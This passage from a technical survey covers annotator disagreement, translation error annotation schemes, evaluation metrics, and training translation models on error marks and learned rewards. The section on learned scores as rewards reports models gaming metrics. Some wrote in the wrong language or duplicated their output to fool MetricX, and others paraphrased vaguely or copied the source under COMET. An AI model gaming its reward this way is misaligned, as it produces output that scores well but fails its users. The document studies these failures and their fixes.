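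Even if the shares were accurate, the policy's outputs wouldn't be as varied as people's opinions. If "tu" earns 0.7 and "vous" earns 0.3, reinforcement learning favours "tu" every time, just as it would with a hard label. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) makes a related point about evaluation. Comparing a model's distribution with the human one shows whether its uncertainty is realistic, but not whether its decisions are good.

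Models trained with verifiable rewards may also be poor at predicting where people will differ, even if they are good at finding a single right answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series with related models tuned on human feedback. The tasks included labeling hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On items that had split the annotators, the reasoning models predicted the distribution of human labels more closely than the other models in only 18% of comparisons. On a random sample, where people mostly agreed, they did so in 62%. Newer models may do better.

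### Careless annotation

One objection to soft labels is that they would preserve the mistakes of careless annotators. If one person in ten pressed the wrong key, the model would learn to give a wrong answer a probability of 0.1.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real variation. Four annotators labeled 500 inference items and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. One item paired the statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator originally decided that the second statement followed from the first, but later rejected their own reason for that label.

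Such mistakes were common. In 188 of the 500 items (37.6%), at least one annotator rejected a reason they had written. Removing the labels and reasons that annotators had given and then rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only the ones that most of the other annotators approved raised it to 0.69, though a filter that removes unpopular answers is almost bound to increase agreement.

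Careless annotation therefore explains part of the disagreement. But after the annotators withdrew the labels they considered mistakes, items still had an average of 1.50 different labels, down from 1.76. The share of mistakes is probably not typical, because the items came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement. Some annotators may also have changed their minds rather than noticed a slip, since they read one another's reasons before deciding.

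The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition used the labels from the first round of this project, before annotators had withdrawn any. Competing systems therefore earned credit for predicting some labels that the annotators who gave them later rejected.

To deal with carelessness, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 workers whose ratings had unusually little relation to other people's, but the second groups of answers remained. Aroyo and Welty count workers as unreliable only if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with any other worker either. This protects a minority that shares a view, such as the three French speakers who would say "vous" to the new colleague. It could still exclude a careful annotator with a reasonable opinion that no one else in the group shared, and this risk is greater when a project can afford only three or four people per item.

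## Marking errors in translations

The earlier figure of 1,000 valid translations is far too low for an ordinary sentence. Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, had annotators build sets of correct English translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. The typical sentence had tens of billions of correct translations.

The annotators typed alternatives for short phrases, and software combined them. For "primer ministro" in the Spanish phrase "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator might list "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government". Each of these fits into "the Italian ___" or "the ___ of Italy", which makes eight phrases. The name can be "Silvio Berlusconi" or just "Berlusconi", and it can go before the title with a comma, after it with a comma, or after it without one. These six Spanish words therefore have 8 × 2 ×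 3 = 48 translations, and the number multiplies as the sentence gets longer.

A single annotator produced a median of 1.5 million translations for an Arabic sentence and 5.2 million for a Chinese one. Pooling all the annotators' sets raised the medians to 21 billion and 26 billion. When Dreyer and Marcu also let the software mix phrases from different annotators, they got 210 billion and 850 billion.

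Some of these combinations are poor English, so the counts are rough. The sets also left out good translations, even though each annotator spent two hours or more on a sentence. Professional translators had independently translated the same sentences, and their versions differed from the nearest one in the set by edits amounting to 19% of their length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of those edits were trivial, such as an optional "the".

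### Scoring by word overlap

For years, researchers scored translations automatically by counting the words they shared with a reference. The best-known metric of this kind, BLEU, dates from 2002. It looks at sequences of one to four words. If $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the translation's length and $r$ is the reference's length, then

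$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The first factor penalizes translations that are shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose the reference for the French medicine leaflet is "Do not take more than 2 tablets a day".

| Translation | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Take more than 2 tablets a day | No | 75.1 |
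| Do not take more than 12 tablets a day | No | 59.7 |
| The maximum dose is 2 tablets a day | Yes | 30.5 |

The correct translation shares only "2 tablets a day" with the reference, so 4 of its 8 words match, as do 3 of its 7 pairs, 2 of its 6 triples and 1 of its 5 four-word sequences. Every sequence in the translation that drops the negation also occurs in the reference, so that translation loses points only for being two words short and gets the highest score.

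BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where some of this unfairness averages out, but much of it remains. When Dreyer and Marcu scored professional translations from Arabic against one other professional translation, the average score was about 40 out of 100. With three references, it rose to about 59. Scores for machine translations of the same sentences rose less, from 31 to 43, so extra references helped the better translations more.

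### What annotators see and mark

Instead of the comparison, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and Error Span Annotation (ESA) use a human reader who marks what is wrong. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reproduces instructions for both schemes.

An MQM annotator reads the source text and one translation of it, without needing a reference. For each error, the annotator:

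1. selects the faulty words,
2. chooses a category, such as omission, grammar or register (the level of formality),
3. grades the error as major or minor.

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because the meaning has changed significantly. A minor error is noticeable and makes the text less clear or less pleasant to read, but doesn't mislead. A formula, not the annotator, produces the score. It adds 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error and 0.1 for each punctuation error, so a higher total means a worse translation.

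In ESA, the annotator highlights the rough area of each error, grades it major or minor without assigning it a category, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. In the version that Almaghout and colleagues used, a score of 67 to 94 means the translation keeps the core meaning with minor mistakes, and 6 to 66 means it keeps only some of the meaning.

The MQM formula can turn a small difference of opinion into a large difference in score. A French manager writes, "Il faudrait rappeler le client demain", meaning that somebody should call the client back tomorrow. The translation is "We must call back the client tomorrow". Two annotators both mark "must" as too strong and "call back the client" as slightly awkward. The first thinks "must" would mislead the reader about how urgent the call is, and grades it major (5 points) and the awkward phrase minor (1 point), for a total of 6. The second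 grades both errors minor, for a total of 2, a third of the first score.

Variants of the formula can widen the gap. *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026), a scheme designed with Arabic dialects in mind, divides the total by the number of words and converts the result to a scale on which 100 is perfect. This translation has seven words, so the two annotators would give it 14 and 71. *LQM* also has a third grade, critical, with a weight of 25.

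### How far professionals agree

The Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT, runs yearly competitions in which people annotate the competing systems' translations. In its 2023 data, WMT23, three annotators independently marked each translation from English to German or from Chinese to English. Almaghout and colleagues measured how well the resulting scores agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

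$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between annotators, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Researchers commonly want at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

Agreement on WMT23 was well below the 0.667 threshold for both language pairs. Almaghout and colleagues also had professionals annotate web texts in 70 language pairs, and only three pairs, all into English, reached the threshold. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, agreement was around zero or negative. The team doubts that 0.667 is realistic for such a difficult task, but scores that agree no better than chance can't serve as labels.

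The marks themselves can also be compared. If one annotator marks five errors, another marks seven, and three overlap, the F1 score is 2 × 3 / (5 + 7) = 0.5. On WMT23, pairs of professionals reached 0.51, although two marks counted as overlapping if they shared a single character. When the severity had to match too, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Agreement was also higher on major errors for ESA on data from WMT25 (0.32, against 0.23 for minor ones), but in the 70 language pairs it was higher on minor errors (0.27, against 0.20 for major ones).

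Low agreement on minor errors matters more as translation systems improve, because those errors become the main difference between the best systems.

### Models as annotators

Almaghout and colleagues gave four language models the same task: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Stronger models exist now. On WMT23, the models agreed with professionals less than the professionals agreed with each other, and the difference was largest for small faults:

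| Type of error | F1 between two professionals | F1 between a model and a professional |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |

WMT25's competition for automatic evaluators included finding the exact position of errors. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best systems reached a character-level F1 of 9–13%, compared with 47% for human annotators. In their own test on WMT25's ESA data, the four models reached 16–18%, compared with 43% for humans.

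In 25 of the 70 language pairs, Gemini's MQM scores agreed with the professionals' scores significantly better than the professionals' scores agreed with each other. But 20 of those pairs didn't include English, and human agreement was especially low there. Almaghout and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that a model can replace people. It may be better evidence of problems with the human annotation, which they suggest using models to look for.

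Other automatic annotators mark far too many errors. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested xCOMET, a program trained to score translations and mark their errors, on paragraphs that people had annotated for WMT25. xCOMET marked an average of 6.77 errors per paragraph, while a human annotator marked 0.72. It also tended to grade errors as major or critical when people had called them minor.

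### Second looks and side-by-side views

Annotators may disagree because they hold different opinions, or because each of them overlooked something. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested this by giving professional annotators translations that already had MQM marks on them. The annotators could delete marks, change them or add new ones. The earlier marks came from the same annotator, from a colleague or from an automatic system, and the annotators weren't told which. These are the results for English to German:

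| Source of earlier marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks per 100 earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 83.4% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 41 |
| A colleague | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% | 55 |
| Automatic system | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% | 202 |

Annotators kept most of their original marks, but they also found 41 new errors for every 100 they had marked the first time. Missed errors therefore explain a good part of the disagreement. Unlike xCOMET, which marked too many errors, the automatic systems in this study marked too few. People marked 2.7 times as many errors as these systems did.

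Annotators might also accept whatever error marks they are shown. To check, Riley and colleagues added false major-error marks to words that none of the three original annotators had marked. Annotators deleted 71% of these false marks in German and 82% in English. They left 25% and 13% unchanged, respectively, and one annotator left 79% unchanged.

A second look raised agreement. For English to German, character-level F1 between two separate groups of annotators rose from 0.324 to 0.394 when both groups worked from earlier marks, though 0.394 still leaves a lot of disagreement. The groups also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal (65.9% of the time, up from 57.2%). No annotator belonged to both groups, so the increase can't come from people agreeing with themselves.

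In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed annotators up to four translations of the same document at once. The annotators marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Simply asking which translation is better would not produce these separate marks and scores.

They tested the method on ten translations from English to Japanese. When annotators saw one translation at a time, two annotators' scores for it differed by 20 points on average. With three on the screen, the difference fell to 17 points, and the time per passage fell from 78 seconds to 54. With four, the difference rose to 19 points.

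On the scale that Zouhar and colleagues used, a 17-point gap can still separate a translation that needs light proofreading from one that needs substantial revision. Annotators marked slightly fewer errors per passage with three translations on the screen than with one (1.5 versus 1.9), so although the side-by-side view made scores more consistent, it did not obviously help people find more mistakes.

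Clearer instructions also reduced disagreement between annotators. In a smaller test with one translation at a time, Zouhar and colleagues added a tutorial, described what each range of scores meant and limited scores to steps of five. The average difference between annotators' scores fell from 15.9 points to 13.4.

WMT has since adopted contrastive evaluation for its main competition. The 2026 conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the official findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

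### Is a reference ground truth?

Annotators also find errors in references. People wrote some of the human translations in WMT26 from scratch and produced others by correcting a machine's output (post-editing). Kanojia and colleagues analysed the human ESA annotations that WMT released and found an average of 1.22 marked errors per passage in the from-scratch translations, 0.30 of them major. The post-edited translations had fewer errors overall (0.81) but slightly more major ones (0.36).

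The from-scratch translations still came first among 44 systems. The post-edited translations came eighth, behind six competing systems, when Kanojia and colleagues averaged the scores with equal weight for every passage, and second when they gave every document equal weight.

The result can also depend on who is judging. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for errors in the WMT26 translations. By its scores, the post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3 across language pairs, the best of any system, while those translated from scratch averaged 13.3.

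Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. Post-edited translations may be more polished, or a model judge may prefer translations that stay close to the source's structure and penalize the freer choices of someone translating from scratch. They note that only human judgements could decide between the two. In the human scores that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, from-scratch translation came first. This supports the second explanation, but only weakly, because the two kinds of human translation covered partly different languages and passages.

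In the Japanese experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, a professional's translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the professional in every version of the test. If a reference is worse than the translation it is used to check, a difference between them may well be due to a flaw in the reference.

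Ten of WMT26's language pairs had no human references. Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for these pairs and six others by choosing from machine translations. Seven models produced up to 26 translations of each of 3,277 documents. Three quality estimation programs, which score a translation against the source text alone, rated the candidates. The team's software then selected one for each document.

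The first selection method sometimes chose a fluent translation into the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, 51 of them in Russian. Any reader of Kazakh would have noticed this immediately, but none of the three scoring programs detected it. A language-identification program flagged 154 wrong-language documents in all, though 9 were false alarms in which it misidentified Indonesian as Malay. Subtracting points from candidates that seemed to be in the wrong language removed all of them.

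The finished pseudo-references ranked systems about as well as human references did. Kanojia and colleagues took passages that also had a from-scratch human translation, scored 30 systems by how much their translations overlapped in characters with each kind of reference, and compared the resulting rankings with the one from human annotators. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the ranking from the pseudo-references scored 0.83 and the ranking from the human references scored 0.82.

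But on those same passages, annotators gave the pseudo-references an average of 78.0 points and the human translations 83.7. Across the whole test set, 15% of the pseudo-reference passages scored below 50. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of the pseudo-references, matched them more closely than any other system did but ranked eighth with human annotators.

Flawed reference translations can still be used to rank systems well over many passages, because errors in individual passages partly cancel out. A correctness label has to be right about one particular translation, so averaging doesn't help.

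### Which errors can be identified reliably

Agreement varies a good deal with the kind of error. In the following results from Almaghout and colleagues, two marks counted as agreement only if they overlapped and had the same category. The last row shows agreement that a passage had no errors.

| Category | F1 on WMT23 | F1 in 70 language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.24 |
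| Addition | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| No error | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Annotators agreed most about errors that change, drop or add meaning, and hardly at all about register, which covers choosing "tu" where the situation calls for "vous". F1 tends to be lower for rare categories, which accounts for some of the difference.

Annotators may also put the same problem under different headings. Magdy and colleagues found this when they applied MQM to translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. Annotators put 60% of the 6,113 errors under "mistranslation" and only 31 under "language register". When the team sorted the errors again using more detailed categories, 904 were cases of formal standard Arabic appearing where a dialect belonged, and 539 were in the wrong dialect. Better categories can correct this kind of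 mismatch, but they wouldn't help when one annotator marks a passage and another sees nothing wrong with it.

Annotators in the study by Almaghout and colleagues agreed most on translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic, with alpha above 0.90 for every kind of text. The instructions left no room for opinion, since any translation in the wrong variety had to get zero, and about 60% were in standard Arabic. The four models received the same instruction but gave the standard Arabic translations high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate, so the models' agreement with the annotators was negative.

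That rule settled in advance whether standard Arabic was acceptable, though another project might have decided differently. Similar rules could cover numbers, names or required terms. It would be much harder to write a rule for what counts as "awkward", or for whether "Time will tell" suits its context.

The F1 scores in the table are all too low to treat one annotator's marks as a complete list of errors, but individual marks are more reliable. When the annotators in Riley's study reviewed a colleague's marks on German translations, they kept or adjusted 79% of them, though they accepted some of the planted errors, which suggests that true agreement is lower. They also added 55 new marks for every 100 already there. A marked phrase probably does contain an error, but an unmarked phrase may contain one that the annotator missed, so a training method that treats every unmarked word as correct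 will reward some mistakes.

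## Training translation systems on errors and quality scores

Error marks can improve a translation system even when annotators miss some errors. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten native German speakers, most of them translation students, to correct some machine translations of English TED talks and just mark the wrong words in others.

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. People also changed far more than they marked. They left 273 sentences (26%) unmarked, but only 3 uncorrected. In a translation of "It was a thick forest", one editor had to fix the word for "thick" but also replaced a good "Es war" ("it was") with the wordier "Es handelte sich um". A weakness of marking is that people can't mark missing words. The participants also agreed less about how much of a sentence to mark (alpha 0.20) than about how much to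 correct (0.54).

To train on the markings, Kreutzer and colleagues gave each word $\hat{y}_t$ of the machine's translation a weight $\delta_t$ and maximized

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \delta_t \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the source sentence. The weight was 0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones, so training made the marked words less likely. For corrections, the model simply learned to produce the corrected sentence.

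Training on about 1,000 sentences with either markings or corrections raised the system's BLEU score from 23.9 to 24.6. A fifth of the corrections, which took about as much work as all the markings, raised it only to 24.1. Three bilingual raters compared a sample of the new translations with the original system's. After training on markings, they preferred the new translation in 43% of cases and the original in 36%, while after training on corrections the figures were 49% and 35%.

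Much of the benefit may have come from knowing which sentences were bad, rather than which words. When the team replaced the marks on individual words with one score per sentence, based on the share of words marked, BLEU fell only from 24.6 to 24.5.

### Penalizing a marked phrase

The yearly WMT competitions have produced many MQM annotations. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) used these annotations to train a small translation model on other systems' errors. They had about 28,000 annotated translations from English to German and 31,000 from Chinese to English.

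Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), applies this loss to each marked phrase:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w \log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

Here $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability the model gives to the whole phrase, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight $w$ is the error's MQM penalty, so a major error counts five times as much as a minor one.

The paper's example shows why the loss covers the phrase as a whole. A system wrote "a blessing in disguise" instead of "a blessing in adversity", and the model splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise". Hardly anything else could follow "dis", so "guise" isn't really a mistake. Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.2 and "guise" 0.95. If the loss penalized each token separately, the gradient on a token's logit would equal its probability, so "guise" would get almost five times as large a penalty as "dis". With the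 phrase-level loss, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.8 for "dis" and 0.05 for "guise", so most of the penalty falls on "dis", where the translation went wrong.

The model trains normally on unmarked words before the first error but does not train on unmarked words after it, because they continue a sentence that already contains an error and that the model should no longer produce.

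Zhang and colleagues measured the results with MetricX, a network trained on human ratings to predict how bad a translation's errors are, so lower scores are better. On English to German, the model started at 4.20. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the translations brought it to 3.57, and TWA brought it to 2.94. On Chinese to English, the corresponding scores were 4.94, 4.25 and 4.09.

For German, they also added the parts of the method one at a time. Leaving the marked words out of training improved the score from 3.57 to 3.49, and penalizing them improved it to 3.33. The largest gain came from ignoring the text after the first error, which improved the score to 2.94.

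A much simpler method did nearly as well as TWA. The team discarded every translation with a marked error and fine-tuned on the remaining translations and human references. This scored 2.95 on German, slightly worse than the 2.88 for TWA with the same references, and there was no significant difference on Chinese to English. Labelling each translation only by whether it had an error therefore provided most of the benefit. The evidence comes only from automatic metrics, and one of them, MetricX, was trained on the same annotations. COMET, a similar metric that wasn't trained on them, also favoured TWA over ordinary fine-tuning.

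### Models that mark and correct

Annotating a model's new translations would require either a steady supply of professionals or a model that could do their job. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's error marks had a character-level F1 of only 19% against human marks.

Developers now use models to mark and correct translation errors. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model from the company Cohere. During its development, the model wrote a draft, a judge model marked the errors, and a third model corrected them. The marking and correction repeated until the judge found no major error, up to ten times. The draft and the corrected version then formed a pair for preference training, which makes the better of two outputs more likely relative to the worse one. This stage raised the model's average score from 76.2% to 80.1%,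 although a language model also judged the translations for that score.

After its first training stage, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error. Cohere kept only difficult documents, because the model would have made few mistakes to learn from on randomly chosen ones. When Kocmi and colleagues separately trained the model to detect errors, human labels alone barely helped. They suspect these labels were too inconsistent, and switched to a strong judge's marks.

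### Learned scores as rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each translation the policy produces, and no annotator could keep up with the thousands of outputs in a training run. A learned metric such as MetricX can provide these scores.

A reference-based metric compares the translation with a human one, and most versions also use the source text. Quality estimation needs no reference, so it can score a translation of any text. This makes it attractive for languages such as Swahili and Kannada, where human translations are scarce.

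Some metrics support both uses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used a later version of MetricX for quality estimation, with scores from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. They found that it could give good scores to outputs that no reader would accept. In one example, the system was supposed to translate into Chinese an English sentence about how the company Ring began when its founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage.

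| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| Chinese text claiming that the company used doorbells to attract customers | −3.70 |
| A translation into Japanese | −3.59 |
| A paraphrase in English | −0.66 |

The English paraphrase, which isn't a translation, got the best score. All three scores are better than −5, the MQM penalty for a single major error.

Training amplified these faults. LLaMAX3-8B, an open translation model, wrote 7.7% of its translations in the wrong language before training with MetricX as the only reward, and 92.4% afterward. As with the verifier that accepted anything containing "python", a flaw that was rare at first spread to nearly all outputs.

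A smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can also use a reference, which follows the translation in the same input text. Liu and colleagues think MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that the first copy matched perfectly.

### WALAR's repairs

Their method, WALAR, adds two checks to the MetricX score. The first is a program that identifies the language of the output. The second counts how many words in the source have a counterpart in the translation. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and pairs two words if each is similar enough to the other. If the source has $m$ words, the translation has $n$, and there are $A$ pairs, the alignment score works out as

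$$r_{\text{wa}} = \frac{2A}{m+n}.$$

Leaving something out reduces the number of pairs, and adding something increases $n$, so both lower the score. The full reward for a translation $y$ of a source $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ r_{\text{qe}}(x,y) + 20\,r_{\text{wa}}(x,y') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{qe}}$ is the MetricX score and $y'$ is the translation with any passages in another language masked. Without the masking, words copied from the source would match themselves and earn a high alignment score.

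Suppose a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation with eight aligned word pairs, for an alignment score of 0.8. A second translation has the same eight pairs but adds ten invented words, which reduces its score to 0.53. If MetricX doesn't penalize the addition and gives both translations −3, the second still gets a lower reward because of its alignment score, about 7.7 compared with 13 for the first.

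Liu and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 254,000 sentences in 22 languages, without reference translations. They tested the models on FLORES-101, a collection of sentences that people have translated into 101 languages. The test covered 1,414 directions, or ordered pairs of source and target languages. They scored the translations with xCOMET and with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that splits text into word pieces the same way for every language.

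These are LLaMAX's results with different rewards. The two quality scores are averages for translation out of the test's main languages. Outputs in the wrong language get the lowest possible xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
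| WALAR, with word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The language check fixed the most obvious fault, but the model then padded its translations, which averaged 79 tokens compared with 62 for the human references. This model still scored slightly higher on xCOMET than the final one, so a developer using only xCOMET would have chosen it, even though its spBLEU score was lower than the untrained model's.

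As the team raised the weight on word alignment from 0 to 20, spBLEU improved from 12.9 to 19.7, while MetricX and xCOMET got slightly worse. The team chose 20 based on spBLEU because training had optimized a learned metric, which might have inflated scores on similar metrics. At a weight of 25, all three got worse.

Over the full test, LLaMAX's average spBLEU rose from 17.3 to 19.5. Its average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which scored the translations from 0 to 100 using the references, rose from 57 to 67. The other two models gained a point of spBLEU or less. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model from 2022 with about a sixth of LLaMAX's parameters, still had a higher spBLEU (24.3) than all three.

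Native speakers also compared LLaMAX's translations before and after WALAR training, without knowing which was which. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the WALAR version 42% of the time and the original 24%, and rated the rest equal. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. This is good evidence that the improvement wasn't just an artefact of the metrics, but it covers only two of the 1,414 translation directions, and the paper doesn't report how many translations the speakers compared.

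### COMET and BLEU together

A translation model can exploit a learned metric even when the metric compares its output with human references. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained translation models with GRPO and tried using only COMET or its quality-estimation counterpart, CometKiwi, as the reward. The reward stayed high while BLEU fell quickly, because the models had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source.

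When the quality reward was the sum of BLEU and COMET, both scores rose together during training. The training curves show that the two metrics stopped diverging, but they don't measure how much better a reader would find the translations.

BLEU can help because its faults differ from COMET's. It gives low scores to text copied from the source and to vague paraphrases, since both share almost no words with the reference. However, it also scored a translation of the medicine leaflet that omitted the negation much higher than a correct paraphrase.

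Suppose a policy produces four translations of the leaflet, and COMET scores the two bad ones slightly higher than the other two. The COMET scores are invented, and BLEU is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Output | COMET | BLEU | Advantage with COMET | Advantage with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take more than 2 tablets per day | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.94 | 1.60 |
| The maximum dose is 2 tablets a day | 0.85 | 0.31 | −0.94 | 0.09 |
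| Be careful with your tablets | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| The French sentence, copied | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.41 | −0.81 |

The COMET scores differ by at most 0.05, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the copied sentence gets a large advantage. Adding BLEU reverses the order, but the correct paraphrase in the second row then gets almost no reward, and training pulls the policy towards the reference's wording.

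A reward that mixes BLEU and COMET fails when both metrics give the same bad translation a high score. BLEU barely penalizes a missing negation, for example, so COMET would still have to penalize it. Unlike WALAR's word alignment, the mixed reward also needs reference translations.

### Errors in a model's reasoning

Many methods from mathematics work on the reasoning that comes before an answer. Ye and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning alone would teach a model to reason about translations, as it can in mathematics, but the reasoning shrank to stock phrases. In Chinese-to-English translation, three sentences made up about 73% of the reasoning, and all three began "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English".

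Losing most of the reasoning lowered quality only slightly. Ye and colleagues compared this approach with one that first trained the model on examples of detailed reasoning. Without the examples, the reasoning averaged 62 tokens instead of 301, and average quality fell from 64.5 to 64.2 on familiar kinds of text and from 66.1 to 65.3 on unfamiliar kinds.

Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, tested whether correcting the reasoning improves the translation. They had two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translate English sentences into seven languages. GPT-5.2 then checked the reasoning for mistakes and found at least one in 73% of Qwen's reasoning texts and 80% of Ministral's. In one case, Qwen's reasoning gave "plumilla", a pen nib, as the Spanish word for a chick's "down", and the model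 used this word in its translation.

Bilingual annotators checked a sample of Qwen's results. For Urdu, they confirmed 93% of the reported errors, and the majority accepted none of the 30 translations. For Spanish, they accepted 24 of 30 translations and confirmed only half the errors. For example, the judge had marked reasonable word choices as errors, along with grammar that a native speaker would accept. It was therefore less reliable where the translations were better.

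Bao and Carpuat then edited the reasoning, gave it back to the same model, and asked for a new translation. The results for German show how often this resolved the reported error and how much it changed the COMET score:

| Change to the reasoning | Qwen: resolved | Qwen: COMET | Ministral: resolved | Ministral: COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express doubt about the faulty step | 1.3% | 0.000 | 41.4% | −0.001 |
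| Delete the faulty step | 3.4% | +0.001 | 50.9% | +0.001 |
| Delete it and reason again from there | 50.3% | −0.002 | 68.9% | −0.072 |
| Write new reasoning with the reference in view | 83.9% | +0.009 | 88.8% | 0.000 |

The small edits had little effect on Qwen's translations and changed Ministral's without noticeably improving them. Reasoning again removed many of the original errors but often introduced new ones. Even reasoning written to arrive at the reference changed COMET only slightly in most languages. The main exception was Urdu, where it raised Qwen's score by 0.107. But the study counted only 1 of the 399 Urdu errors as resolved, so its resolution rates may not be reliable for Urdu.

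In Natalia's problem, correcting the wrong doubling changes the answer, but these models' translations seem to depend much less on any one reasoning step. Rewarding or penalizing individual steps may therefore have little effect on the translation, even if the step labels are correct. Training on marks in the translation itself, as TWA does, avoids this problem.

The experiment may understate the influence of reasoning. The models received the edited text in the prompt, with their own reasoning switched off, and may have followed it less closely than reasoning they were generating at the time. Qwen's reasoning also averaged 39 sentences, so a wrong word choice could remain elsewhere in it after the edit. Larger models might behave differently.

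### Language models as judges

By 2026, developers were replacing metrics such as xCOMET with general language models prompted to score translations. Kocmi and colleagues compared several evaluators with human ratings of about 24,000 translated passages in ten languages. For each pair of translations, they checked whether the evaluator agreed with people about which was better, or that the two were equal.

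| Evaluator | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| spBLEU | 43.7% |
| xCOMET | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4, scoring fluency and accuracy separately | 51.0% |

The language model is better, but its judgments still differ from people's on about half the pairs. The learned metric, xCOMET, is barely better than counting shared word pieces. This may be partly because strong systems now make few obvious errors, so xCOMET's bias toward certain wordings affects the scores more.

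Cohere also used a language model as the judge for reinforcement learning. The translations became more accurate, but the average score slipped from 80.1% to 80.0% because quality fell in a few languages with little training data. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's weakness in those languages. A short round of preference training, aimed mainly at the affected languages, raised the average to 81.8%.

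Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Translate-R1*, also reward translations with a language model's scores, but they don't trust such a judge to check their training data in low-resource languages. They needed to translate English questions without changing the correct answers, so their pipeline translates each question back into English and the judge compares the result with the original. This way, the judge only has to read English. In a separate audit of the evaluation questions in low-resource languages, Claude Opus judged 98.4% faithful to the original.

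This suits a mathematics problem, where the translation mainly has to preserve the answer. It would miss some errors that matter in ordinary translation. "Tu viens demain ?" and "Vous venez demain ?" both translate back into English as "Are you coming tomorrow?", so a judge who reads only the English can't tell whether the translator chose the right form of "you".

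## Errors in open dialogue

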